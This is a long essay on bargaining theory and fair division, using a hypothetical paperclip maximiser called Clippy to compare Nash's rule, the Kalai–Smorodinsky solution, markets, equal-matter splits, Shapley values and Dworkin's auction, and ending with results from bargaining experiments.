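Nash's rule can violate monotonicity. In a different store, each side could have at most 100 units, and the efficient deals run in straight lines from (0, 100) to (75, 75) and on to (100, 0). Nash's rule picks (75, 75). Clippy then invents a machine that makes paperclips from humans' scrap, so it gets 70 crates even when humans have everything they want. The efficient deals now run in a straight line from (0, 100) to (100, 70). Clippy can have more than before at every level of human good except zero, but the largest product is now at (100, 70), so Clippy gets 5 fewer crates under Nash's rule. A maximiser that foresaw this would not build the machine. With the machine, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side about 77.

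But the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution violates independence, which can look just as odd. Suppose Clippy's factory in the two-stock example can't make more than 300 crates. Nash's rule still gives the same deal, because Clippy was getting exactly 300. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, Clippy's best prospect drops from 350 to 300, so the deal moves from (512, 276) to about (528, 244). Clippy loses 32 crates, even though the 276 it was getting is below the new limit.

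No rule can avoid both problems while keeping the three shared axioms. Nash's rule is the only rule that satisfies those axioms and independence, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the only one that satisfies them and monotonicity, and the two give different answers.

So the choice between the rules depends partly on whether unused options should count as bargaining chips. Giving up a deal that strongly favours you seems like a concession, and concessions usually earn something in return. But the other side would never have accepted the deals at the far ends of the line. In *Fair Bargains*, Mariotti thinks independence makes sense for one person choosing rationally but is hard to defend as a requirement of fair arbitration. He quotes the game theorist Ken Binmore, who thought that reading Nash's axioms as criteria for fair arbitration was a misunderstanding. Mariotti still thinks Nash's rule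 is fair, for a reason that doesn't involve independence.

### Points and prices

Some procedures that people can use without knowing any bargaining theory also produce the same two deals. In the *adjusted winner* procedure, introduced by Brams and Taylor for disputes such as divorces, each side spreads 100 points over the goods. The procedure then has two phases (Bredereck, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Adjusted Winner*). First, each good goes to whoever gave it more points. Then the side that is ahead hands over goods, starting with those it values least relative to the other side, until the totals are equal, with one good split between the two sides if necessary.

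Humans could make 500 of their 650 units from the organic matter, so they give it 77 points and the metal 23. Clippy gives the metal 86 and the organic matter 14. In the first phase, humans get the organic matter, worth 77 points to them, and Clippy gets the metal, worth 86 points to it. Clippy then hands over 8% of the metal, or about 12 tonnes, which leaves both sides with 79 points. This is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Raith and Welzel (1998), in *Adjusted Winner*, show that the procedure gives this solution for a class of division problems, and how to modify it to give Nash's solution.

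A market in which both sides have equal budgets also produces Nash's deal. Suppose each side has 100 tokens with no other use, and prices are set so that together they buy everything. Organic matter then has to cost 2 tokens a tonne and metal two thirds of a token a tonne. Humans get 5 units of good per token spent on organic matter and 1.5 per token spent on metal, so they buy only organic matter. Clippy gets 3 crates per token spent on metal and half a crate per token spent on organic matter, so it buys only metal. Both stocks sell out, and the result is (500, 300).

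Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2016) explain in *Competitive Fair Division under additive utilities* that an equal-budget market always maximises the product of the utilities when the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its parts. They describe the market as equalising opportunities, since each side could have afforded the other's bundle but preferred its own. In their account, the points procedure equalises welfare, measured as a share of the value each side places on the whole.

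They prefer the market partly because the points procedure rewards a small, nearly undetectable lie. Clippy gets no organic matter under either procedure, so its claims about organic matter would be hard to check. Suppose it claims that a tonne would make 1.5 crates instead of 1. Under the points procedure, it then has to move some of its points from metal to organic matter. Its metal is now worth only 80 points, so it appears to be doing worse than it is and is given more metal. Humans end up with 4.5 extra tonnes of metal instead of 12, and Clippy makes 291 crates instead of 276. In the market, the same lie changes nothing. Clippy would have to claim more than 6 crates a tonne to get any organic matter, and humans could then see how many crates it actually made. Both rules are still open to bigger lies.

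The market also handles the discovery of new materials better. In an example adapted from Bogomolnaia and Moulin, humans, Clippy and a stapler maximiser share three materials. Each party gets its favourite, which it values at 60% of the total. Then a fourth material is found that is useless to humans but valuable to the other two. In the market, the other two share it and humans keep their 60%. The points procedure takes some material from humans, leaving them with about 56%, because the discovery raised the most that the others could get and so made their existing shares a smaller fraction of it.

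A party that can use any material does worse in the market. Say the store holds 100 tonnes each of organic matter and metal, humans can use only organic matter, and Clippy can make a crate from a tonne of either. In the market, both materials cost the same, so humans buy all the organic matter and Clippy buys all the metal. Humans get everything they can use, while Clippy gets 100 of a possible 200 crates, no more than if the two sides had split each material equally. Adjusted winner gives each side two thirds of its best result, so humans get 67 tonnes of organic matter and Clippy gets 133 crates.

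Bogomolnaia and Moulin accept as a valid objection that the market doesn't reward flexibility, but they think the points procedure rewards it too much. In their example, three parties each want a different good, and a fourth likes all three goods equally. The market gives the fourth party a quarter of each good, while the points procedure gives it half. Clippy can make paperclips out of nearly anything, which makes it about as flexible as a party can be, so it should generally prefer the points procedure.

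### One material and different appetites

In the single-resource example, both sides can use the same 100 tonnes of material. If neither gets any without a deal, and each values every tonne it receives equally, both rules give 50 tonnes each, whatever units the two sides count in. If one side gets *h* tonnes, the Nash product, *h* × (100 − *h*), is largest when *h* is 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each side the same fraction of its best result, which here is half. *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* notes that in problems this simple, every standard solution gives each side at least half of its best result, so only the even split is possible here.

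A paperclip maximiser might reach the same split even if it doesn't care about the axioms. In *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen 2020), two players each choose how tough to be. Being tougher gets a player a larger share, but it also makes the talks more likely to collapse and leave both with nothing. A player with the larger share has more to lose from a collapse and so has less reason to be tough, which makes an equal split the only stable outcome. In the simplest version of the model, the talks collapse half the time, but Rasmusen shows that other assumptions can make this risk as small as we like. The argument assumes only that each player wants a larger share, which is true of a paperclip maximiser.

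For humans, though, the first few tonnes probably matter more than the last few. One way to model this is to let human value grow as the square root of matter, so that four times as much matter does twice as much good. Another is to let human value grow steadily up to 10 tonnes and then stop. Clippy's value stays proportional to tonnes in both cases.

| Human value | Rule | Tonnes for humans | Humans' share of their best result | Clippy's share of its best result |
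| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proportional to matter | Both rules | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| Square root of matter | Nash | 33 | 58% | 67% |
| Square root of matter | Kalai–Smorodinsky | 38 | 62% | 62% |
| Sated at 10 tonnes | Nash | 10 | 100% | 90% |
| Sated at 10 tonnes | Kalai–Smorodinsky | 9.1 | 91% | 91% |

Nash's rule gives less matter to the side that benefits less from having more, because it keeps moving matter as long as one side's gain rises by a larger percentage than the other's falls. In the square-root case, if each side has 50 tonnes, moving one tonne to Clippy gives it 2% more paperclips and reduces the humans' good by only 1%. The rule stops at 33 tonnes for humans and 67 for Clippy, where moving a tonne either way changes both gains by about 1.5%. Compared with an equal split, humans have a third less matter but do only 18% less good, while Clippy has a third more paperclips.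 If humans have no use for more than 10 tonnes, they give up 40 of their 50 tonnes and lose nothing.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives a similar split because it gives each side the same fraction of its best possible result. In the square-root case, an even split of the matter would give humans 71% of the value they would get from all of it, but Clippy only 50%, so humans must get less than half of the matter.

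Anyone who thinks fairness means equal matter will object that humans get less because they are easy to please. Humans may not even be easy to please. The utilities come from choices between gambles, so the square root means only that humans are indifferent between 25 tonnes for certain and a coin toss for all 100. That could be because they are content and have little use for more, or because they need the first few tonnes too badly to gamble with them. Both rules treat the two cases alike. Rasmusen finds that the more risk-averse player also gets a smaller share in his model, and reports the same for models in which players take turns making offers. A paperclip maximiser with an unlimited appetite doesn't have this weakness, since it cares only about the average number of paperclips.

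The effect disappears if the matter can't be divided. De Clippel (2009), in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, points out that attitudes to risk don't matter if the only possible results are that one side gets its prize, the other does, or neither does. If the 100 tonnes were a single unbreakable block, humans and Clippy would toss a fair coin for it, whatever the shape of the human utility curve. In the square-root case, the coin toss would give humans half the utility of their best result on average, so they would prefer the 33 tonnes they get when the matter can be divided.

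### The exchange rate behind Nash's rule

Nash's rule doesn't need an exchange rate between paperclips and human good, but its answer implies one. It is easier to see where this rate comes from if we start with a case where the parties can pay each other.

The *Shapley value* is the standard way to share money that a group has earned together. If the members join one at a time, each adds some amount to the total. A member's Shapley value is the average of what they add over every possible order of joining. When a merchant and a customer share a gain of $10, the first to join adds nothing and the second adds $10. Each comes second in one of the two possible orders, so each gets $5.

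In 1963, Harsanyi found a way to do something similar without money. For two parties with a fixed disagreement point, the method amounts to setting an exchange rate between their gains, choosing the deal with the largest total at that rate, and giving each side half of the total. At most rates, this requires a payment that nobody can make, so the method uses a rate at which no payment is needed. If a crate counts for 1 unit of human good, the largest total in the two-stock example is 800, at (500, 300). Each side is due 400, so humans would owe Clippy 100 units. If a crate counts for 1⅔ units, the largest total is still at (500, 300), but Clippy's 300 crates are now worth 500, so each side already has half and no payment is needed.

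At 1⅔, then, the two simple rules that disagreed so badly in the earlier table, equal numbers and largest total, choose the same deal, and no other rate makes them agree. The deal is always Nash's solution. A later writer started from the other end, looking for a version of the Shapley value that works without money, and arrived at the same rule before learning that Harsanyi had got there first. This makes Nash's product look less arbitrary. (Harsanyi's method also covers larger groups and cases with no fixed disagreement point, where threats come into it.)

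Mariotti's argument for Nash's rule is also about exchange rates. He imagines an arbitrator who believes there is a true rate but can't find it out. Suppose it is 1.75 units of human good to the crate. Nash's deal then gives one side 525 and the other 500, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky deal gives one side 512 and the other 483. Both the larger and the smaller amount are higher under Nash's deal, so someone who didn't care which side got which would have to prefer it. Mariotti proves that Nash's rule is the only scale-free rule that never picks a deal that is worse than another available deal in this way, whatever the true rate is.

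I'd call this a good argument for disputes between people.

It is weaker for humans and Clippy, because it assumes that a true rate exists. To support this, Mariotti quotes a passage on how we can compare other people's well-being in principle, even if we never get the details right, because we don't doubt their minds' "essential similarity to our own". Clippy's mind may not be similar to ours in that way.

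### Lives, paperclips and staples

The main objection to both rules is that they ignore what the gains are. The implied rate of 1⅔ has nothing to do with the worth of a human life or a paperclip. If the store held 100 tonnes of organic matter instead of 50, Nash's rule would give (1000, 300), and a crate would count for 3⅓ units of human good. The extra food would double the rate without making paperclips any more valuable.

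De Clippel makes a similar complaint about bargaining theory in general. In one of his examples, two people who don't mind risk can share up to $4, and Nash's rule gives them $2 each. In another, one of them could make up to $16 and the other up to $4, and the rule gives them $8 and $2 on average. In a third, they are sharing apples and bananas. The three problems look identical when drawn as graphs of utility, so the rule has to treat them as the same problem. De Clippel concludes that there is no straightforward argument for treating such different situations alike, though he doesn't conclude that the answers are wrong.

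He also offers a partial repair, which is to state the axioms in terms of goods and preferences instead of utilities. Nash's rule still follows if we add that preferences about unavailable outcomes don't matter. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also follows from similarly restated axioms, but only if the parties may bargain over more than one good. This doesn't help humans, because the restated axioms still refer only to which goods are available and what each party prefers, not to what the goods do for anyone.

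A defender of the rules can reply that strangers have to accept this if they are to reach an agreement. Any rule that gave humans more because lives matter more would need an exchange rate that Clippy has no reason to accept, and Clippy could just as well propose one that favours paperclips. That explains why the two sides might settle on a scale-free rule, but it doesn't show that the result is fair. Mariotti's arbitrator ignores how the gains compare only because he lacks the information. Mariotti thinks that if the arbitrator knew that playing the trumpet meant twice as much to one neighbour as playing the drums did to the other, he should use that fact in deciding how long each may play. Most people would say they know something at least as relevant about how a year of food and shelter compares with a crate of paperclips, but neither rule uses that knowledge. If a stapler maximiser held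 the humans' key, and could make as many crates of staples from each material as humans could make units of good, either rule would give it exactly the same tonnes as the humans.

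## Would an equal division of matter be fair?

Under the simpler *equal-matter rule*, each side has the same mass of matter arranged to its liking, regardless of how much utility it gets from that matter. In the single-resource example, humans and Clippy would get 50 tonnes each.

Under this rule, if the matter is a shared stock, like the store with two locks, each side takes half of it by weight. If each side already owns some matter, they agree that for every tonne humans turn into paperclips, Clippy will turn a tonne into something humans want.

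### Why use a weighing scale?

The main attraction of dividing matter equally is that an arbitrator can check the division by measuring mass, without knowing what either party values. The arbitrator doesn't need an exchange rate between paperclips and human good, a list of best and worst outcomes, or an opinion on whether the paperclip maximiser feels anything.

Agents also gain nothing by exaggerating. If humans claimed that anything less than 190 tonnes was useless to them, they would still get 100 of the 200 tonnes in the store. Having an insatiable appetite doesn't help either, though it did under Nash's rule.

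With more than one material, the two sides still have to settle who gets which. Suppose each takes 100 tonnes from the store, and humans take only metal. The result is (100, 150). As before, both sides gain by swapping metal for organic matter, tonne for tonne, until humans have all the organic matter. Humans then have 50 tonnes of each material and Clippy has 100 tonnes of metal, which gives (550, 200). Nash's rule gives (500, 300), so equal division of matter gives humans 50 more units and Clippy 100 fewer crates than Nash's rule does.

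This works because the two sides prefer different materials. If Clippy could make 3 crates from a tonne of organic matter instead of 1, both sides would want the organic matter. Giving the sides equal weight would then allow (550, 200), (100, 250) and every outcome between them, and each side would again have a reason to exaggerate.

### Making things for each other

In the swap version, humans own 100 tonnes of metal and Clippy owns 100 tonnes of organic matter. Without a trade, humans make 100 units of good and Clippy makes 100 crates of paperclips. If they swap everything, humans make 1000 units and Clippy makes 200 crates. They can get the same result without shipping anything if humans turn their metal into paperclips and Clippy turns its organic matter into what humans value, as long as each does this as well as the other would.

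The exchange rate is a more useful guide to whether the swap was fair than the figures for each side's gain, which can't settle the question even though human good has gone up tenfold and the number of crates has only doubled. A tonne of metal makes twice as many crates as a tonne of organic matter, so Clippy gains if it gets more than half a tonne of metal for each tonne of organic matter it gives up. Humans gain if they give less than ten tonnes of metal for each tonne of organic matter they get. One for one is close to the end of this range that is best for humans. If they had to give three tonnes of metal for each tonne of organic matter, they could get only 33 tonnes, and the result would be about (333, 267).

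There is some case for trading one for one here, since Nash's rule and an open market would give the same result. At any price inside the range, humans want to sell all their metal and Clippy wants to sell all its organic matter, and the two quantities match only at one for one. (The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution favours Clippy more, letting it keep about 27 tonnes of organic matter, for a result of (733, 227).) But Nash's rule and the market agree with one for one only because the two stocks weigh the same. If humans owned 300 tonnes of metal, the market price would be three for one, and both the market and Nash's rule would give (1000, 600). A tonne-for-tonne swap would stop when Clippy ran out of organic matter, at (1200, 200).

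*The Mad Scientist Decision Problem*, a forum discussion, describes a similar trade without the equal weights. Alice, a computer scientist, has two AIs ready to run, one with human values and one a paperclip maximiser, and tosses a coin to decide which to start. The human-friendly AI wins and later finds out about the toss. The question is whether it should do something for the losing maximiser, given that the maximiser reasons in the same way and would have done something for humans if it had won. One participant imagines the friendly AI building vaults of paperclips wherever there is spare aluminium, while a victorious maximiser would have preserved cities of humans among its mountains of paperclips. In this picture each side grants whatever it can most easily give up, without weighing one side's values against the other's.

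Another participant suggests that the friendly AI would turn 60% of the universe into paperclips, and that the maximiser would have left 40% of it to humanity. Humans prefer a certain 40% to an even chance of everything or nothing. The maximiser cares only about its average share, which rises from 50% to 60%. Under an equal division of matter, each AI would give up half, so the maximiser would average 50%, the same as from the coin toss alone, and humans would get all the benefit of the deal. If the value humans get grows as the square root of their matter, any share above 25% would be better for them than the toss, and Nash's rule would give them about 37%, close to the participant's 40%.

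### Tonnes, joules or litres

The equal-matter rule doesn't need a unit of utility, but it does need a measure of matter, and mass is only one candidate. Suppose organic matter holds three times as much usable energy per tonne as metal. The 50 tonnes of organic matter then hold as much energy as the 150 tonnes of metal, so an equal split of energy can give humans all the organic matter and Clippy all the metal. Suppose also that a tonne of organic matter takes up eight times as much space as a tonne of metal. In the table below, each side gets half of the store by the measure listed, in whichever materials suit the two sides best.

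| Measure | A tonne of organic matter counts as | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mass | 1 tonne of metal | (550, 200) |
| Usable energy | 3 tonnes of metal | (500, 300) |
| Volume | 8 tonnes of metal | (344, 316) |

Humans lose more than a third of their good if matter is divided equally by volume instead of by mass, so they will favour mass and Clippy will favour volume. The two are again arguing over units, as they were with utilities.

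Choosing a physical unit in effect sets a price. An equal split by mass treats a tonne of organic matter as worth one tonne of metal, and an equal split by energy treats it as worth three. The energy split agrees with Nash's rule only because three tonnes of metal happens to be the price at which the equal-budget market sold both stocks. If the store held 100 tonnes of organic matter, that price would fall to one and a half tonnes of metal because organic matter would be less scarce. The energy split would still value a tonne of it at three tonnes of metal, since its energy content would not change.

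There might still be one physical quantity that every agent needs, whatever its goals. The economist Robin Hanson debated this on a mailing list in 1997 with Wei Dai, whose examples caused problems for Armstrong's rule. Entropy is roughly a measure of disorder. Every useful activity creates some, even erasing one bit of computer memory, and the total never falls. *Negentropy* is how much more entropy a system can take in before it reaches its maximum, and *free energy* is energy that can do work. Hanson argued that negentropy, not free energy, is the real resource. Dai replied in *Re* (1997) that negentropy is what one ultimately cares about, but that free energy is "certainly a real resource" as well, because the most negentropy an agent can extract from a source is the agent's free energy divided by the source's temperature.

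Because of the division by temperature, a joule can do twice as much if the source is half as warm. Dai adds that if the universe is open, meaning it keeps expanding and cooling, sufficiently patient civilisations would do better to save their mass and energy until it gets colder. Equal stocks today would then be worth more to whoever can wait. Clippy is extremely patient if it values a paperclip that exists for a second in the distant future as much as one that exists for a second now.

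### Things that weigh nothing

Some of what people want isn't matter. For example, they might want nobody anywhere to be tortured. Suppose Clippy runs its factory with minds that suffer, and replacing them with minds that don't would mean making one fewer crate of paperclips. Humans might care about this replacement more than anything else in the deal, and they could make up for Clippy's loss twice over by giving it a tonne of metal.

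The equal-matter rule has no sensible way to count this change. If it counts as zero tonnes, humans owe nothing for it, and Clippy has no reason to give up the crate. If the whole factory now counts as matter arranged to humans' liking, they owe Clippy a factory's weight of paperclips in return for one crate. A smaller problem is that the rule doesn't specify whose share matter belongs to when it pleases both sides, such as the clips in a library that uses a great many of them.

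Giving each party an equal share also makes the result depend on how many parties there are. Clippy could build a second maximiser with the same goal and ask for two thirds of the store, and humans could respond by counting each of their eight billion people as a party. Nash's rule has the same weakness because it multiplies one gain per party, so in the single-resource example a second maximiser would also raise the paperclips' share to two thirds. When the parties bring their own matter to a joint project, one way to avoid the problem is to base shares on the tonnes each party contributes.

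### Sharing a black hole

Wei Dai gave an example of such a project, based on the idea that an advanced civilisation needs somewhere to put its waste entropy. *The ultimate refrigerator* (Dai 1997) had suggested using black holes because they are very cold. At the temperature of the cosmic background radiation, about 3 kelvin, erasing a bit requires at least 2.87 × 10⁻²³ joules. Near a black hole with the mass of the sun, it would require about 10⁻³¹ joules, hundreds of millions of times less.

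Hanson pointed out in the same exchange that a black hole's entropy grows as the square of its mass, while more familiar uses of matter yield entropy only in proportion to mass. He worried that heat would flow very slowly into something as cold as a black hole. Dai calculated that a civilisation with a complete shell at 1 kelvin around a black hole of the sun's mass could extract 6.5 × 10²³ bits of negentropy a second using only 6.2 watts.

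Years later, Dai turned this into a problem of fair division in which many individuals each own some matter. If they put all of it into one black hole, the negentropy they get is the square of the total mass, in suitable units. Two owners with masses *A* and *B* would get *A*² and *B*² from separate holes, but (*A* + *B*)² from a shared one. The difference, 2*AB*, is their gain from trade. The gain is the same even if one of them will use the negentropy for people and the other for paperclips.

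Dai used the Shapley value to divide the total, giving each owner the average of what it adds over every order of joining. Suppose humans bring 1 unit of mass and Clippy brings 2, so that the total is 9. Humans add 1 if they join first and 5 if they join second, so they get 3. Clippy adds 4 if it joins first and 8 if it joins second, so it gets 6. In general, an owner with mass *A* gets *A* times the total mass. Shares are therefore proportional to mass, and Dai thought this seemed fair. Equal shares could give an owner less than it would get alone. If Clippy brought 3 units and humans still brought 1, the total would be 16 and each side would get 8, but Clippy could get 9 alone.

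The Shapley value is not always proportional to mass. Suppose humans have mass 1, Clippy has mass 2, and output is the cube of the total mass, so together they produce 27. Humans would add 1 if they joined first and 19 if they joined second, so their Shapley value would be 10 and Clippy's would be 17. Proportional shares would be 9 and 18. One participant proved that the two methods agree for all contributions only if output is a multiple of the total mass, a multiple of its square, or a sum of the two. Dai's black hole example happens to meet this condition.

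The two methods differ over how to share the gain. In the cube case, humans could produce 1 alone and Clippy 8, so pooling gains them 18. The Shapley value gives each side 9 of that, while proportional shares give humans 8 and Clippy 10. The argument for the Shapley value is that neither side could have had any of the 18 without the other, and under this split each would lose the same amount if the other left. The economist Hervé Moulin calls this property *equal impact*. The argument for proportional shares is that Clippy brought twice as much matter, and it is hard to see why a tonne should earn less because its owner has another one.

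The disagreement grows as output rises more steeply with mass. If output were the fifth power of total mass, most of it would come from pooling, and the Shapley value would give humans 44% of the output for bringing a third of the matter.

### Moving mass between friends

Proportional shares have another advantage over the Shapley value, under which an agent can gain by giving some of its matter to an ally before the division. Suppose a stapler maximiser joins the cube project with no matter of its own. The Shapley values are 10 for humans, 17 for Clippy and 0 for the stapler maximiser. If Clippy first gives the stapler maximiser one of its 2 units of mass, all three bring 1 unit and each gets 9. Clippy and the stapler maximiser now have 18 between them instead of 17, and if the stapler maximiser hands back 8½, both are better off than before. Humans drop from 10 to 9, although the black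 hole contains the same matter.

Only shares proportional to mass completely prevent owners from gaining by passing matter among themselves. Suppose the total mass and the number of owners are fixed, and an owner's share never changes when other owners pass matter among themselves. Each share can then depend only on the owner's own mass. If an owner with 2 units gives one to an owner with nothing, nobody else's share changes, so the pair's joint share can't change either. If owners with nothing get nothing, two owners with 1 unit each must together get what one owner with 2 units would get, so each gets half as much. The same reasoning applies to every other fraction, so shares must be proportional to mass.

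A defender of the Shapley value replied that it allows this kind of manoeuvre but treats all possible alliances equally. Humans could just as well have allied with the stapler maximiser. The Shapley value also applies to joint projects of any kind, while proportional shares make sense only if everyone contributes the same sort of thing. In the two-stock example each side contributes a key, and the weight of the keys is no basis for dividing the store.

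Even with black holes, mass isn't obviously the right measure of a contribution. One could instead divide in proportion to the negentropy each side could have produced alone. In the original case, humans could have produced 1 and Clippy 4, so humans would get 1.8 of the 9 instead of 3.

If both sides can use negentropy, it might at least serve the role that money does between people. But Dai admitted that the value people create from negentropy might not be proportional to its amount, and then it was unclear why they should divide the negentropy rather than the value. He also asked why individuals should own matter at all, since our intuitions about a fair division would change drastically if they didn't. Without individual ownership, nobody can claim a larger share for having brought more, and some form of equal shares looks more natural.

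### Dworkin's auction

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *What Is Equality?*, a two-part article of 1981, that egalitarians should equalise resources, not welfare. As *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000) summarises his view, shares should be "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive". People may end up with less because they chose to consume instead of investing, but not because they have less natural ability.

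Dworkin's view is close to the equal-matter rule, because neither gives anyone extra for having wants that take more resources to satisfy, but Dworkin doesn't measure shares by mass. The most literal kind of equality would give everyone the same amount of each good. In the two-stock example, each side would get 75 tonnes of metal and 25 tonnes of organic matter, for a result of (325, 175). This is wasteful, since the deal at the bend gives humans 54% more and Clippy 71% more.

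Dworkin proposes an auction instead, in which everyone has the same amount to spend. Pomona College's *Dworkin Notes for September 24* explain that the size of a person's share should reflect its opportunity cost, meaning what other people give up by going without it. The result should pass the *envy test*, which requires only that nobody would trade their bundle for anyone else's and, according to the notes, has nothing to do with the emotion.

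If the auction works like the equal-budget market described earlier, it gives (500, 300). The two sides reach the same result if they start with identical bundles and trade at three for one, with humans giving 75 tonnes of metal for Clippy's 25 tonnes of organic matter. Humans then have 50 tonnes and Clippy has 150, which on this view are equal shares.

Other divisions also pass the envy test, so the test alone isn't enough to select that deal. Identical bundles pass without any auction, which supports critics who deny that the test and the auction are conceptually connected. Equal mass passes too. At (550, 200), Clippy could make only 150 crates from what humans have, so it wouldn't trade places. In this store, an equal split by any physical measure passes if the measure counts a tonne of organic matter as something between half a tonne and ten tonnes of metal, because those are the rates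 at which Clippy and humans, respectively, would exchange the two. All three measures in the table are inside that range.

Critics also complain that Dworkin's auction works only under highly idealised conditions, and having only two bidders makes this worse. Humans only need to outbid Clippy, which would never pay more for organic matter than half the price of metal. If humans can buy all the organic matter for just over that, they have enough left to buy 62.5 tonnes of metal, and the result is about (562.5, 175). Clippy can try the same with metal, for which humans would pay at most a tenth of the price of organic matter. If it succeeds, the result is about (325, 317.5). These are the two ends of the range of efficient deals that pass the envy test, so the auction may narrow the choice no further than the test does unless something forces the bidders to treat prices as given.

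Another problem is that Clippy may have tireless machines that get far more out of a tonne than human workers can. Dworkin considered auctioning people's labour with everything else, but rejected the idea. He thought talented people would envy the untalented and become slaves to their own talents, because they would have to buy back their free time at the high price others would pay for it. *Talent, Slavery and Envy in Dworkin's Equality of Resources* (2004) disputes both claims, and argues that leaving labour out creates an inequality between the talented and the untalented that egalitarians can't justify. When the envy test includes labour, the question for the store is whether humans would swap their 50 tonnes and their own workforce for Clippy's 150 tonnes and its machines, if the machines worked for human ends. They might well, and we can find out without comparing lives with paperclips,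 because the test depends only on what humans would choose for themselves.

An equal division can also be unfair when agents have different needs. Dworkin would compensate disabled people according to the insurance that people would have bought if they had all faced the same risk of disability. One objection, given in notes from Pomona College, is that the average policy might not cover what a disabled person needs, in which case the division could fail the envy test. Clippy needs no food or shelter, but if humans needed 60 of the 100 tonnes in the single-resource example to stay alive, an equal split would kill them. They couldn't buy the 10 tonnes they lacked because they would have nothing to offer Clippy except the same material.

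## What do people choose when equal shares and equal benefits come apart?

When one side benefits more from each tonne than the other, a division can equalise the tonnes or the benefits, but not both. Since the 1970s, researchers have given people small versions of this choice, using poker chips, lottery tickets and fruit. None of the participants had values as unusual as a paperclip maximiser's, but the results show which splits people find natural, and how much that depends on what they know.

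### Chips worth one cent or two

In *Two-person bargaining*, Nydegger and Owen (1974) tested Nash's axioms on 60 male undergraduates. They sat the students in pairs across a table, paid each student a dollar for coming, and gave each pair something to divide. If a pair couldn't agree, each student got only the dollar.

Ten pairs had a dollar to split, and in all ten each player took 50 cents. Ten other pairs also had a dollar, but one player in each pair could get no more than 60 cents. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would give that player 37.5 cents, because the limit lowers the most he could get. Nash's independence axiom implies that the limit makes no difference, and all ten of these pairs also split the dollar equally.

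The last ten pairs had 60 poker chips, which one player could cash in for 2 cents each and the other for 1 cent. If money stands for utility, the different cash values only change the units, so both scale-free rules give each player 30 chips, worth 60 cents to one and 30 cents to the other. All ten pairs instead gave 20 chips to the player who got 2 cents per chip and 40 to the other, so each player earned 40 cents. Each pair earned 80 cents in total, 10 cents less than if they had split the chips equally.

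Nydegger and Owen concluded that people compare their gains whenever they can. These students could do so easily because both would end up with cents. But the test assumes that a student's utility is proportional to his winnings, which a critic could deny.

### Lottery tickets for unequal prizes

Roth and Malouf (1979), in *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining*, avoided this problem by having players divide lottery tickets instead of money. A player with 40% of the tickets had a 40% chance of winning their own prize, and otherwise got nothing. If we set the utility of nothing at 0 and of the prize at 1, holding 40% of the tickets has a utility of 0.4, whatever the player's attitude to risk. Tripling a player's prize changes only the unit in which we measure that player's utility, so a scale-free rule has to divide the tickets as before.

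In one game, one player could win $1.25 and the other $3.75. Equal tickets would give them average winnings of 63 cents and $1.88. To equalise their average winnings at 94 cents, the player with the smaller prize would need 75% of the tickets. The players bargained anonymously by typing messages at separate terminals. In eight pairs, each player knew only their own prize, and they split the tickets almost equally, with an average difference of 2.5 percentage points. In eleven pairs, both players knew both prizes, and the one with the smaller prize got about 35 points more than the other (roughly 67% against 33%), which is more than halfway from equal tickets to equal average winnings.

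Nash's rule may describe people who can't compare their gains. Roth and Malouf (1982) tested this in a second experiment, reported in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, using chips worth 1 cent to one player and 3 cents to the other. When pairs had 100 chips to share and knew both values, the player whose chips were worth 1 cent got about 35 more chips than the other. When each player knew only their own value, the average difference was zero.

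In another game, the first player gave up two chips for each chip the second player received, so the first could have at most 150 chips and the second at most 75. Both players could see this, even if they didn't know what the other's chips were worth. A scale-free rule that gives 50 chips each in the ordinary game has to give 75 and 37.5 in this one. But when players knew only their own chip values, they still ended up with about 50 each. Under the rule, the difference would have been 37.5 chips, but the average difference was 7 when the chips had equal values and 4 when they didn't.

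These players equalised whatever they could both see. When they could see only chips, they equalised chips, so they weren't following Nash's rule even when they couldn't compare their winnings. When they could also see money, they moved most of the way towards equal money.

This gives some support to the equal-matter rule as a fallback for humans and Clippy, since both can measure mass. In the single-resource example, people who bargained like this would presumably settle on 50 tonnes each. But the players in the experiment could have compared their winnings if a monitor hadn't blocked any message that revealed them. Humans and Clippy could know everything about each other's goals and still have no common unit for comparing their gains. It isn't clear that people would bargain the same way in that situation, since someone who knows that the other side is making paperclips may not care whether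 the tonnes are equal.

People also seem unwilling to waste things for the sake of equality. In another lottery game, one player could have up to 60% of the tickets and the other up to 30%. They could get equal shares only by leaving tickets unused. Of 19 agreements, 17 gave the players 60% and 30%, and one gave them 30% each. So if humans had no use for more than 10 tonnes, most people would probably let Clippy have the rest.

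The students who sat face to face all chose exactly equal money, while the anonymous players' choices varied widely. Roth and Malouf had wondered whether anonymity explained the difference, and their anonymous players' choices still varied widely when the players divided chips instead of lottery tickets. Facing the other person probably makes it harder to insist on a larger payoff. That pressure would be weaker, or absent, between a human negotiator and a machine.

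### Offers that the other side can refuse

In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Someone who cared only about their own winnings would accept any positive offer. *Other-Regarding Preferences*, a survey by Cooper and Kagel (2013), reports that proposers in developed economies typically offer 40–50%, and that responders reject small offers so often that offering this much also roughly maximises proposers' earnings.

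In *Fairness in Ultimatum Games with Asymmetric Information and Asymmetric Payoffs*, Kagel, Kim and Moser (1996) ran ultimatum games with chips that were worth more to one player than to the other, and varied whether the proposer, the responder or both knew both values. For example, if a chip is worth 3 cents to the proposer and 1 cent to the responder, splitting 100 chips evenly gives the proposer $1.50 and the responder 50 cents. The proposer can call that an equal split, but a responder who knows both values can object that an equal split would give the responder 75 chips, so that each gets 75 cents.

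Schmitt (2004), in *On Perceptions of Fairness*, also gave players chips of unequal value. Proposers offered less money when the chips were worth more to them than when the chips were worth more to the responder. When both sides knew all the values, responders refused more often overall and were more likely to refuse an offer of any given size. Schmitt concluded that proposers were choosing offers the other side would accept, not trying to be fair.

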